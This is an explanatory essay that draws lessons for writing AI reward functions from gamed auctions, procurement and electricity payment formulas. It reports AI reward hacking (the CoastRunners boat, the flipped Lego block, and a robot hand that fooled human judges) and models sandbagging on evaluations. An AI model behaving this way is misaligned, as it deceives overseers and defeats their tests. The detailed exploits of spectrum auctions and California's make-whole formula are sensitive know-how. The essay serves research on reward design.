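# Lessons from gamed auction and procurement rules for writing reward functions

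## Payment rules and reward functions: what they share and where they differ

A payment rule sets in advance what a person or firm will receive or owe for its actions. Governments write such rules to sell radio licences, buy roads and limit what electricity companies may charge. A reward function has a comparable role in artificial intelligence. During training, it scores an AI system's behaviour, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever designs a payment rule or reward function gets the behaviour it rewards most, which may not be the behaviour they intended. Economists have analysed failures of payment rules for decades. AI researchers have begun to borrow from that work, and how much of it they can use depends on how alike payment rules and reward functions are.

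In 2000, Turkey's government auctioned two mobile-phone licences one after the other, and it set the reserve price of the second (the lowest price it would accept) equal to the price that the first had fetched. According to Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, one firm bid far more for the first licence than it could be worth if a rival held the second. The firm had worked out that no rival would pay that much, and the second licence stayed unsold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence is worth 100 to a firm that faces a rival on the other licence and 180 to a firm that does not. Any winning bid between 100 and 180 then shuts the rival out and still leaves a profit. *Predatory Bidding in Sequential Auctions* models the sale this way and shows that a correctly designed sequence could have sold both licences and raised more revenue. The rule gave firms an incentive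 to bid this way, but the high price alone does not prove that the firm planned it, because a very high bid can also be an honest overestimate.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar problem with an AI system trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the system raced. Instead, the system settled into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

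In each case the designer treated a number as a measurement, but the party under the rule could set that number. The price of the first licence in Turkey was supposed to indicate what a second licence was worth, and the score in CoastRunners how well the boat was racing.

### The rules and the vocabulary

An auction sets a price through competition between bidders. In an ascending auction, such as the sale of a painting, bidders openly raise the price until no one will go higher. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret final bid. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction. When a government is buying, the auction runs in reverse and the lowest bid wins. The procurement contract then states what the supplier must deliver and how the agency will calculate the bill, for instance at an agreed price per tonne of asphalt.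 A regulatory formula computes a payment or a permitted price from figures such as a firm's costs or output, often year after year and for firms that never bid for anything. Bidders, contractors and regulated firms are all participants, meaning that they act under a rule and gain from it.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to train an AI system, called the learner. The learner tries actions, the reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the learner so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a way of choosing an action in each situation. For language models, designers can rarely write the reward by hand because no formula captures what makes an answer good. They usually train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model.

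Most of these rules pay for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A loophole is behaviour that a rule permits and pays for even though it defeats the rule's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. The equivalent in training is reward hacking, in which a learner scores well through behaviour that the reward's designer did not intend. In another example from the paper, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. These conditions are easy to overlook until someone has watched the arm.

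A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction (Vickrey, 1961). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a bidder values an item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, leaving a surplus of 3. A bid of 12 gives the same result, and a bid of 5 loses the item. If the bidder values the item at only 5, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, a loss of 2. Honest bidding is safe because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays. The Turkish rule lacked that separation in an unusual way, because a firm's bid in one sale set the price of entry for its competitor in the next.

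Under a strategy-proof rule, participants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but the result may still be poor. Klemperer mentions a second-price sale in New Zealand in which the winner bid NZ$7 million and paid the runner-up's bid of NZ$5,000.

### Loopholes, market power, collusion and fraud

Bad outcomes under a rule have several causes, and collections of auction failures often include cases of more than one kind. One cause is market power, the advantage of being the strongest participant. When the drugs company Glaxo bid £9 billion for its competitor Wellcome in 1995, two other companies were considering offers of about £10 billion and £11 billion. Neither made an offer, because bidding would have cost tens of millions and Glaxo, to which Wellcome was worth a little more, could top any rival. Glaxo's advantage did not depend on a quirk in the rules, though an open contest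 did help it.

Collusion is an understanding among participants not to compete. It may be explicit and illegal, but Klemperer's 2000 discussion paper, also titled *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, treats tacit coordination, which is often legal, as the much bigger concern. Two firms used their bids to divide a German spectrum sale in 1999, and Klemperer understood their conduct to be entirely lawful. His 2002 lecture on the same auctions, *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, opens with a disclaimer that none of the behaviour it discusses need have broken any rule or law. Fraud, such as billing for work that never happened, is different because the contract forbids it, and the designer's difficulty is detecting it.

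It is therefore more useful to sort the cases by what the profit depends on than by legality. A rule has a loophole if one participant of ordinary size, acting alone and telling no lies, can profit at the expense of the rule's purpose. The Turkish bid seems to be such a case. If the profit depends on a partner, a false statement or great size, the cause is something other than a loophole, even where the rule made the behaviour easier.

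The sorting matters because these causes do not carry over to training equally well. A single learner has nobody to collude with, so evidence about loopholes applies to it most directly. Something similar to fraud can also occur in training. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when people judged that it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

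### How far the correspondence goes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour a designer wants and works back to the rules that would produce it. Garrido-Merchán calls reward design "a one-agent mechanism design problem" and matches the terms of the two fields one by one.

| Auctions and contracts | Training | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | Reward function | What the designer writes |
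| Social choice function | Specification | What the designer wants to happen |
| Equilibrium behaviour | Learned policy | What the rule brings about |
| Failure of incentive compatibility | Reward hacking | The wanted behaviour is not the best-paid behaviour |

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. A rule is incentive compatible if the behaviour the designer wants is also the participant's best choice. Strategy-proofness is a strong form of this, in which that behaviour is best whatever the others do. A designer picks a reward function R, and training moves the learner toward the policy π*(R) that scores highest under R, but the designer cares about a different quantity, V(π*(R)). With several bidders, an equilibrium takes the place of the single best policy. On this reading, a learner that hacks its reward is doing what R rewards,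 not malfunctioning. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor taking advantage of a badly written contract.

Because the designer sets the rule before others respond to it, the best rule need not match the designer's own preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a language model whose objective includes a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. The model initially gives a slanted answer to a political question 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. If the rewards equal those values, the neutral share rises only to about 23 percent, and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share reaches about 69 percent and the average 1.69. The same effect occurs in auctions. If bidders' values are spread evenly between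 0 and 1, a seller who wants revenue should commit to refusing every bid below one half, even though accepting a lower bid on the day would earn more than not selling.

The match is looser in two places than the table suggests. First, textbook incentive compatibility concerns honest reports, but the boat only took actions. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) address this by requiring obedience as well as honesty, so that an AI system must find it best both to report truthfully and to take the action the designer recommends. Reward hacking like the boat's violates the obedience requirement.

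Payment rules and reward functions also differ in what they cost. A government pays for every incentive it offers, whereas Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI system can be free and unlimited, which in some of their models lets the designer bring about any outcome. Wang and colleagues cap the reward, even though a larger one would cost no more money, because a very large reward can push a language model so far from its starting behaviour that it produces poor or incoherent text with a high score. The two positions differ partly because Bergemann and colleagues start from a system whose preferences are already in place, while Wang and colleagues start from one whose behaviour the reward is still changing.

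Another part of economics studies gaps in rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat a reward function as an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete too, but they work tolerably well because culture and law supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this view to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right action and the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. Nobody can list all the pairs, and nobody knows how to turn human values into numbers for the ones they can list. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead uses the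 multi-task model, in which agents shift effort toward whatever the designer measures.

### Four differences that the evidence has to settle

A firm enters an auction already wanting profit and knowing things about its costs that the government does not. A badly written rule changes what the firm does without changing what it wants. A learner's dispositions, by contrast, come partly from the reward itself. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment spreads into broader misbehaviour. If that is typical, a loophole in training does a kind of lasting damage that a loophole in a road contract does not. Like a firm, though, a trained system can hold private information. Bergemann and colleagues assume the designer knows neither its preferences nor its abilities, and note that a capable system can pass for a weaker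 one but not the reverse. It is unclear whether loopholes in payment rules ever change the participants themselves as well as their conduct.

A developer can also stop a training run, read through what the learner did, change the reward and start over from the same point. A government that has sold its licences badly cannot take them back and try again, and Klemperer's lecture describes many auctions as one-off events. The ability to start over ought to be a large advantage, but it depends on seeing the problem. OpenAI's researchers could see it just by watching the boat. Bergemann and colleagues cite models that strategically underperform on evaluations, and repeating the same test on such a model may add little. Electricity markets are the closest thing in government to repeated trials, because they run continually and their operators can revise the rules. However, Klemperer observes that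 repetition in these markets also helps bidders learn to cooperate.

Courts and reputation restrain firms even where the payment rule does not. When the broadcaster BSkyB tried to buy the football club Manchester United in 1999, the purchase would have given it 7 percent of whatever anyone paid for the league's television rights, and so a reason to bid harder than its rivals for them. The British government blocked the deal largely for that reason, which nothing in the auction rules would have done. A learner in training has no licence or future customers to lose, unless the designer builds some counterpart into the reward. The restraints on firms are also limited. Klemperer judges much tacit collusion hard to challenge in law, and fines in some of the European licence sales might have needed to reach billions of dollars to deter anyone. A reward designer can copy only the payment rule, and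 it is hard to tell how much of the good conduct under it came from the rule and how much from fear of a regulator.

The last difference is that a learner can try far more strategies than a firm, and it doesn't need to understand why a strategy works. Firms hire advisers and consider a handful of plans. Klemperer expects bidders to follow strategies whose logic is very clear, but is less sure they will when finding the right bid takes advanced mathematics, so an obscure loophole in a payment rule may go unused for years. Krakovna and colleagues warn that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a poorer one would have stayed close to the intended solution. A rule may therefore have held up against firms because their search was limited. But the designer can also use this search for red-teaming, by setting a learner to exploit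 a draft rule before anyone relies on it.

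## Case reports: auctions whose rules bidders exploited

Firms try fewer strategies than a learner does, but with billions at stake they have searched hard enough to find gaps that expert designers missed. Most of the well-known examples come from sales of radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile phones and broadcasters use. Reports on single auctions show in detail how a rule failed, but not how often rules fail, because economists write up failures more readily than uneventful sales. Klemperer, who collected many of these cases, also says that "most auctions work extremely well".

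### Bids that carried messages

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction, in which bidding stays open on every block until no one wants to bid on any of them. Each new bid on a block had to beat the standing bid by at least 10 percent, a rule that keeps prices from rising in tiny steps. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. T-Mobil, the only other credible bidder, bid less in that round. Under the 10 percent rule, the lowest bid T-Mobil could then make on blocks 1 to 5 was almost exactly 20 million, the same price Mannesmann had bid on the other five. T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and left the others alone. The auction closed after two rounds, with each firm paying the same low price for half the spectrum.

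The evidence of intent is unusually good. One of T-Mobil's managers told a newspaper that there had been no agreement with Mannesmann, but that T-Mobil had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer. Mannesmann could also enforce the offer, because the format let it push up the price of blocks 1 to 5 if T-Mobil kept bidding on blocks 6 to 10. Because the profit depended on a partner, this was tacit collusion rather than a loophole, and the 10 percent rule only gave the firms a convenient code.

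Klemperer suggests that auctioneers could make bidders use round numbers, fix the increments in advance, hide the bidders' names, or sell larger packages that are harder to share out. Similar signals appeared a year later in Germany's sale of third-generation (3G) mobile licences. Klemperer (2001) reports in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* that Vodafone-Mannesmann ended a number of its bids with the digit 6, which observers took as a proposal to stop while six bidders remained. This time the signal did not keep the price low. Deutsche Telekom kept bidding until revenue per person reached 94 percent of the British level, then stopped without having driven anyone out, which Klemperer finds hard to explain as profit-seeking.

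The United States used the same format on a much larger scale. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's airwaves, offered 1,479 licences in 493 local markets. After each round, it published every bid with the bidder's name. Seeing each other's bids helps bidders assemble licences that work well together and gives them less reason to fear overpaying. Bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum.

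US West and a smaller company, McLeod, both wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378 on the FCC's list. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs the contest round by round. In round 59 US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. The last three digits matched Rochester's market number. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 and raised its bid for Rochester again. In round 64 US West bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market, where McLeod held the high bid at $56,000. McLeod reclaimed Marshalltown and stopped bidding for Rochester. The two punishing bids cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid both of them.

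Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, explain how experienced designers could overlook the risk in a bid's last three digits. When bids run to hundreds of millions of dollars, a bidder who is simply competing does not care about those digits. Designers who modeled bidders as competing therefore had no reason to restrict them, and bidders soon found a use for them.

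Cramton and Schwartz also tried to measure how common the practice was. They searched all 23,157 bids for cases in which a bidder that had just been outbid on a licence retaliated by bidding against that rival in a market where it had shown no recent interest. A program flagged 559 candidates after round 40, and the economists confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. In 23 of these the bids contained a market number, and in 19 of the 37 the retaliating bidder won the licence it was after. Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but those six won about 40 percent of the spectrum, weighted by population.

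The cost of signalling to the government is harder to establish. Comparing licences won after signalling with similar licences elsewhere suggests that the government lost only $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think this understates the damage. Firms signalled where a rival was already driving up the price, so those licences were not cheap to begin with. A threat that everyone understands can also lower prices in markets where nobody has to carry it out. On the two blocks of spectrum open to all bidders, the six signalling firms paid about $3.06 per person covered and other firms paid $4.41, after adjustment for differences between markets. That gap fits an unspoken threat, though the six firms may also have been better at finding bargains. Cramton and Schwartz may also have missed some signals, because they usually left out cases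 where a rival withdrew immediately after a single uncoded bid, which they could not distinguish from coincidence.

Legal action had little effect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), coded bids had reduced what the government received for licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. US West was not one of the three firms. The settlements included no finding of guilt and no penalty, only a promise not to use trailing digits again, as RCR Wireless reported in *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. By then the FCC had already changed its software to prevent the practice.

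The FCC's new software made bidders choose an amount from a menu instead of typing one. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe the usual menu, which listed nine amounts, from the minimum acceptable bid to about 80 to 90 percent above the standing bid. In a large auction in 1995–96, before the change, 49 percent of bids exceeded the minimum. In three large auctions after the change, at most 1.5 percent did.

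The menu kept bidders from putting codes in their bids, but they could still retaliate without codes. In the 1996–97 auction, NorthCoast was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast made a single bid, with no market number in it, for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. Two rounds later, NorthCoast won Canton. A decade later, with menus in place, Cavalier Wireless topped T-Mobile's standing bid on Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and did not bid on Hawaii again.

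As a second fix, the FCC hid bidders' names until the 2008 auction was over, so that a firm could no longer be sure whom to punish. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo count 38 bouts of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in the 2008 auction, although bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008. They warn that this doesn't prove hiding names reduced retaliation, because the licences, the firms and other rules had also changed. Some bidders argued that secrecy hurt small firms, which could no longer reassure lenders by pointing to better-known companies bidding for the same licences.

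These cases apply most directly to training that involves several AI systems, though experiments are needed to find out whether AI bidders collude. The designers also made a more general mistake, which was to let bidders choose something that the designers' model treated as irrelevant. The first fix then removed the form of the exploit that people had noticed but left the incentive in place.

### Figures that a bidder could set

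The Turkish licence sale of 2000 is closer to the single-learner problem, because the winning firm needed no partner. The government presumably linked the second licence's reserve price to the price of the first to stop the second from selling too cheaply.

The Turkish rule linking the two licences made exclusion profitable in cases where an ordinary auction would have prevented it. In the earlier invented example, a licence is worth 100 with a rival and 180 without one. Once a firm holds the first licence, keeping the second from a rival is worth 80 to it, but the rival would pay up to 100. The rival would therefore win the second licence in an ordinary auction, even if the first winner could bid for it. With the link, the first winner excludes its rival without buying anything more. Mobile markets often favour exclusion even without such a rule. Klemperer observes that firms' joint profits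 are generally higher when there are fewer of them, so existing firms will often pay more to keep a newcomer out than the newcomer will pay to get in.

Turkey's government then considered new arrangements for selling the second licence. Klemperer asks how much this would hurt its later auctions. A reserve price works only if bidders believe the seller will keep the item when no bid reaches that price, and if the seller relents once, bidders learn to wait.

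Russian auctions of oil and gas leases could go ahead only if at least two bidders had registered, a rule that used the number of registrations as a measure of competition. Marshall and Marx found that bidding was often vigorous when more than two had registered, but many auctions with exactly two ended after a single bid, and many of the firms in these auctions never won a lease anywhere in the data. The likely explanation is that one real bidder had registered twice or had found an agent to register as well. This is an inference from a pattern, and no firm has confirmed it the way T-Mobil's manager did. If it is right, some of these bidders also misrepresented who they were, which makes the case closer to fraud than the Turkish one.

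### Bids that cost nothing to abandon

Australia sold satellite-television licences by sealed bid but set no penalty for failing to pay. Sealed bidding is meant to commit each bidder to its best offer. Instead, two bidders each submitted many different bids for the same licences and, after considerable delays, defaulted on the bids they turned out not to like. Klemperer takes this account from John McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994).

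Suppose a bidder can default on a winning bid without penalty. It submits sealed bids of 100, 90, 80 and 70, and the best competing bid is 65. It defaults on its three highest bids and wins at 70. The bidder was sure to beat any rival offering less than 100, yet it pays little more than it needed to, and the seller loses the pressure to bid high that a sealed bid is supposed to create. Any bidder could have done this alone, and the rules permitted it, so the missing penalty was a loophole in the narrow sense. The obvious fix is to make default expensive.

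Free default also benefits a firm that submits only one bid, because a bid it can abandon is an option, a right to buy without an obligation to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a licence is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, and that nobody will know which until after the auction. A bidder that must honour its bid can offer at most 100, the average. A bidder that can walk away will pay only if the licence turns out to be worth 150. At a price of 120, it makes 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average profit of 15. It can therefore outbid a firm that intends to pay. Klemperer adds that bankruptcy gives this advantage to small, poorly financed firms, because better-financed competitors cannot default as easily.

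The largest case arose from a rule intended to help small firms. The FCC reserved one block of licences in its 1995–96 auction for companies with low revenues, gave them a 25 percent discount and let them pay in instalments. NextWave won 37 percent of the spectrum on offer, measured by bandwidth and population, for $4.2 billion. Bajari and Yeo call it the largest defaulter in FCC auctions up to that point. The FCC took back NextWave's licences and included them in an auction that ended in January 2001, where bidders offered almost three times what the licences had originally fetched. Most of those bids did not lead to a sale, because federal bankruptcy law had let NextWave keep its licences. It later sold licences in 23 markets to Verizon for $3 billion.

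This record doesn't prove that NextWave planned to default, because a company that sincerely overestimated the mobile market would have left the same one. But the designer had a problem in either case, because the rule rewarded both optimism and calculation.

Later FCC rules made bidders pay for defaulting. In 2021 the FCC was setting an "additional default payment percentage" for an upcoming auction, and its *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS–3) Licenses* (2025) still requires payments in advance. Advance payments have an advantage over later fines, since a bankrupt firm may be unable to pay a fine. In training, if a reward counts a learner's best attempt and doesn't penalize failures, the learner could benefit from making many reckless attempts, much as the Australian bidders made many bids.

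### A British design in other markets

In the spring of 2000 Britain became the first country to auction 3G licences. It had four mobile operators and at first planned to sell four licences. The operators already had customers, brand names and masts, so an ascending auction would probably have deterred everyone else. The designers instead proposed a hybrid. An open ascending stage would run until five bidders remained, and those five would then make sealed bids for the four licences. A newcomer that reached the last stage would have some chance of beating an operator that bid too cautiously. The hybrid did well in laboratory tests.

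Then it became possible to sell five licences, and the designers switched to an ordinary ascending auction. No firm could win more than one licence, so with four existing operators, at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, and the firms could not easily divide the licences among themselves. Nine newcomers bid against the four operators, and the sale raised 39 billion euros.

The Netherlands used the British format that July, but it had five existing operators for its five licences. The strongest outsiders formed partnerships with the operators, which left one weak newcomer, Versatel. Telfort, one of the operators, wrote to Versatel threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding, arguing that a firm certain to lose could only be trying to raise its competitors' costs or gain access to their networks. Versatel complained to the government and then withdrew. Klemperer suggests the government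 took no action because expelling Telfort would have left five bidders for five licences and ended the auction immediately. The sale raised less than 3 billion euros, against a forecast of almost 10 billion.

The Dutch auction also had a smaller flaw. The government believed it could not legally set binding minimum prices, so the rules lowered the minimum on any licence that attracted no bid at the start. Bidders could sit out some rounds. All but one did, and the minimums fell toward zero.

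Switzerland copied the British format for four licences at the end of the year. It allowed firms to merge their bids until the last minute, and in the week before the sale the number of bidders fell from nine to four. The government postponed the auction for a month and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders argued successfully that it was legally bound by the rules it had announced. They paid little more than the reserve price, which per person was about one-thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had earned. Britain had kept the right to cancel its own sale in such circumstances.

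Klemperer's figures for the nine European auctions show how widely the results varied. Every country except Denmark used some form of ascending auction.

| Country | Date | Offered | Bidders | Euros per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
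| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | 95 |

After seeing the Dutch result, Italy tried to fix the British design with a rule that let the government withdraw a licence if there were no more serious bidders than licences. Like the Russian registration rule, it used the number of bidders as a measure of competition. Six firms entered for five licences, and one of them, Blu, left after less than two days, when the price was barely above the reserve. Officials suspected that Blu had entered only to keep the fifth licence on sale for the others, but an investigation found no evidence of this.

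Austria copied Germany's design, in which firms assembled their own licences from blocks, and set a reserve price of one-eighth of what the German sale had raised per person. Six firms were bidding for twelve blocks, so the obvious split was two each. Before the auction, Telekom Austria said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks but would bid for a third if a rival did, and the bidding stopped soon after it started.

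### Warnings and rival explanations

Warnings given before an auction are more valuable as evidence of a design flaw than explanations given after it has gone badly. Klemperer predicted in a May 2000 paper, quoted in the Dutch press, that very few newcomers would enter an auction like the Dutch one, which took place that July. Emiel Maasland made the same prediction in a Dutch economics journal in June. Both were right about the number of bidders, which theory links closely to the auction format. However, Klemperer was not a neutral observer, because he had been the principal auction theorist advising the British government, and his account credits the British design team with choosing a format to suit its market.

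Falling valuations, the most obvious alternative explanation, seem to account for only part of the low Swiss revenue. Investors lost faith in 3G during 2000, and European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions. Analysts' estimates for the Swiss sale fell from as much as 1,000 euros per person to between 400 and 600 in the week before it was due to begin, but the sale raised only 20. Klemperer also cites a study by Roland Meeks of the share price of Swisscom, one of the winners. When the field fell to four bidders, the price jumped by an amount that implied a saving of about 570 euros per person across the auction. The margin of error was 320 euros either way, but even the lower end is far above what the bidders paid. In 2001, when estimates had dropped to around 50 euros, changed valuations do explain most of the low revenue, and Klemperer does not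 blame the Belgian or Greek designs.

One view attributes more of the Dutch result to weak competition policy. On this view, the format became hopeless for newcomers only after Ben, the weakest of the five Dutch operators, joined forces with Deutsche Telekom, and a competition authority that blocked such partnerships might have saved the auction. Klemperer accepts this possibility but argues that the format encouraged the partnerships. In an ascending auction, two strong firms that combine have little to fear from weaker ones, whereas in a sealed-bid auction their partnership may draw in others who hope to beat it. The two explanations are hard to separate with only a handful of sales.

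Bidders also learned from earlier auctions. The auctions that succeeded for sellers were the first of their kind, namely Britain's simple ascending auction, Germany's auction of blocks and Denmark's sealed-bid sale. By the time another country copied a design, firms had learned how to play it and which of their rivals were strong. No later auction attracted more than seven bidders. If this is the main explanation, a rule's success in its first use is weak evidence that it will work again. A learner meets the same reward many times in training, so a rule that works only until participants understand it would offer little protection.

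No country ran its sale under two designs, so how much another design would have earned is open to argument. Klemperer is confident that the hybrid would have earned more in the Netherlands, because he has reason to think that Versatel would have made a sealed bid above the price at which it withdrew. Most governments, however, cared less about revenue than about placing licences with the firms that could make the best use of them, and Klemperer says he cannot assess whether any of the auctions achieved this.

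Denmark offers the closest thing to a test. Like the Netherlands, it had four existing operators and four licences. Its designers had read Klemperer's warning and chose sealed bids, and they kept the number of bidders secret so that the operators would have to bid as though a newcomer might be present. One newcomer entered and beat an existing operator to a licence. The sale raised 95 euros per person, almost double what most analysts expected. Hong Kong had planned a similar sale around the same time, but its strong operators lobbied successfully for a simple ascending auction, and only four firms entered for four licences. The comparison favours the Danish design, although the two places differ in much besides their auction rules.

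Sealed-bid auctions have failed too. When Britain auctioned regional television franchises in 1991, it required every bidder to submit a detailed programming plan for the region, which took work to prepare. In two regions, the only bidder worked out that nobody else had prepared a plan. Klemperer reports that the existing broadcaster won the Midlands by bidding one-twentieth of a penny per head of population, while several other regions sold for between £9.36 and £15.88 per head.

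## Enforcement records: payment formulas in electricity markets

Unlike licence sales, electricity markets run every day, so a firm can try a bid, see the result and adjust, much as a learner does in training. American regulators can also demand a firm's internal documents when they suspect abuse, so their files show what traders planned as well as what they bid. One of the most detailed files covers the bank JP Morgan, whose traders made large profits between 2010 and 2012 from power plants that lost money at market prices.

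### Why grid operators top up market prices

Electricity is hard to store, so supply has to match demand at every moment. In much of the United States, an independent grid operator matches them through two markets. In the day-ahead market, power plants offer energy for each hour of the next day, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that will meet expected demand. The real-time market runs shortly before each hour and corrects the plan. A plant that sold energy a day ahead can either produce it or buy it back at the real-time price, in effect paying another plant to produce it. Plants normally receive the market price, whatever they bid.

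That price does not always cover the costs of a plant that the system needs. *Electricity Market Design Flaws and Market Manipulation* (Hogan, 2014) traces the problem to start-up costs and minimum output levels. Suppose, with invented figures, that demand is 130 megawatts for one hour. Cheap plants can supply up to 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour. The only other plant costs $45 per megawatt-hour and cannot run below 50 megawatts. The operator turns it on and cuts the cheap plants back to 80. Any extra demand would now be met by a cheap plant, so the market price is $30, and the expensive plant loses $15 on each of its 50 megawatt-hours. Raising the price to $45 would not help, because the cheap plants' owners would then want to run them at full output and supply would exceed demand. The operator instead pays the market price plus a make-whole payment of $750.

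California's make-whole payment was based on a plant's bids rather than its actual costs. A plant could bid up to twice its estimated cost for its minimum output. It could bid as low as −$30 per megawatt-hour for anything above that, in effect offering to pay the grid operator to take the power.

### How Strategy A worked

JP Morgan acquired the rights to run several gas-fired plants in southern California when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and usually cost more to run than the market paid, yet JP Morgan owed $170 million a year in rent for them. Other companies were running them until at least the end of 2010. In the meantime, JP Morgan rented two more units at Huntington Beach to learn the market, and they lost money for eight months.

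In September 2010 its traders found a better way to bid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power in the United States, calls it Strategy A in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). For a unit's first 91 megawatts, the traders bid the highest price the rules allowed, $8,199 an hour. That is about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost of $45, when day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35. For the rest of the unit's output, up to about 225 megawatts, they bid −$30, the lowest price allowed.

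The negative bids lowered the average. Over one hour at full output, the first 91 megawatt-hours cost $8,199 and the other 134 cost minus $4,020. The total was $4,179, or $18.57 per megawatt-hour, well below the market price. The software therefore often selected a unit that it would usually have rejected at its true cost.

The unit bid −$30 but received the market price for that energy. As in a second-price auction, this cheap part of the offer won the sale without setting its own price. But the operator had to pay at least the full bid for the expensive part.

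At a market price of $32, a unit running at full output would earn $7,200 an hour, which exceeds its combined bid of $4,179, so no make-whole payment would be due. The traders avoided this by buying back the energy above the minimum in the real-time market. They usually offered about 120 percent of the day-ahead price, which was often just enough, and the operator then told the unit to drop to 91 megawatts.

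California's payment formula included a factor that measured how much a plant had delivered of its day-ahead sale above the minimum. When the unit dropped to 91 megawatts, this factor fell to zero, which largely cancelled the effect of the −$30 bids on the make-whole payment. The zero factor also made the formula ignore the unit's market earnings on its first 91 megawatts, so the operator paid the full $8,199 on top of those earnings. At a market price of $32, the payment and the market earnings together come to about $122 per megawatt-hour for power that cost about $45 to produce.

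The accounts of one Huntington Beach unit for 22 September 2010, before rent, show the result:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Energy bought back in real time | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| **Result at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| **Profit** | **$125,382** |

Over six months the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but made $27 million once make-whole payments were included. In October 2010 the traders sent executives a spreadsheet with a "blue sky" estimate that similar bids could earn between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion by 2018, after rent, if the operator kept responding in the same way.

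### A formula that had passed its audit

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the state's grid, has a legally binding rulebook, called a tariff, that required it to subtract all of a plant's market revenue from its bid when calculating the plant's top-up payment. The formula for this was in a separate manual, and it missed some of the revenue when a plant delivered less than it had sold. According to FERC's *Order Conditionally Granting Petition for Declaratory Order* (2013), the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the formula just before its introduction in April 2009 and found it consistent with the tariff. By July 2010 the utility Southern California Edison had raised concerns that the formula overpaid generators. CAISO answered that the concerns were about existing rules, which were not at issue in that case. JP Morgan began Strategy A two months later.

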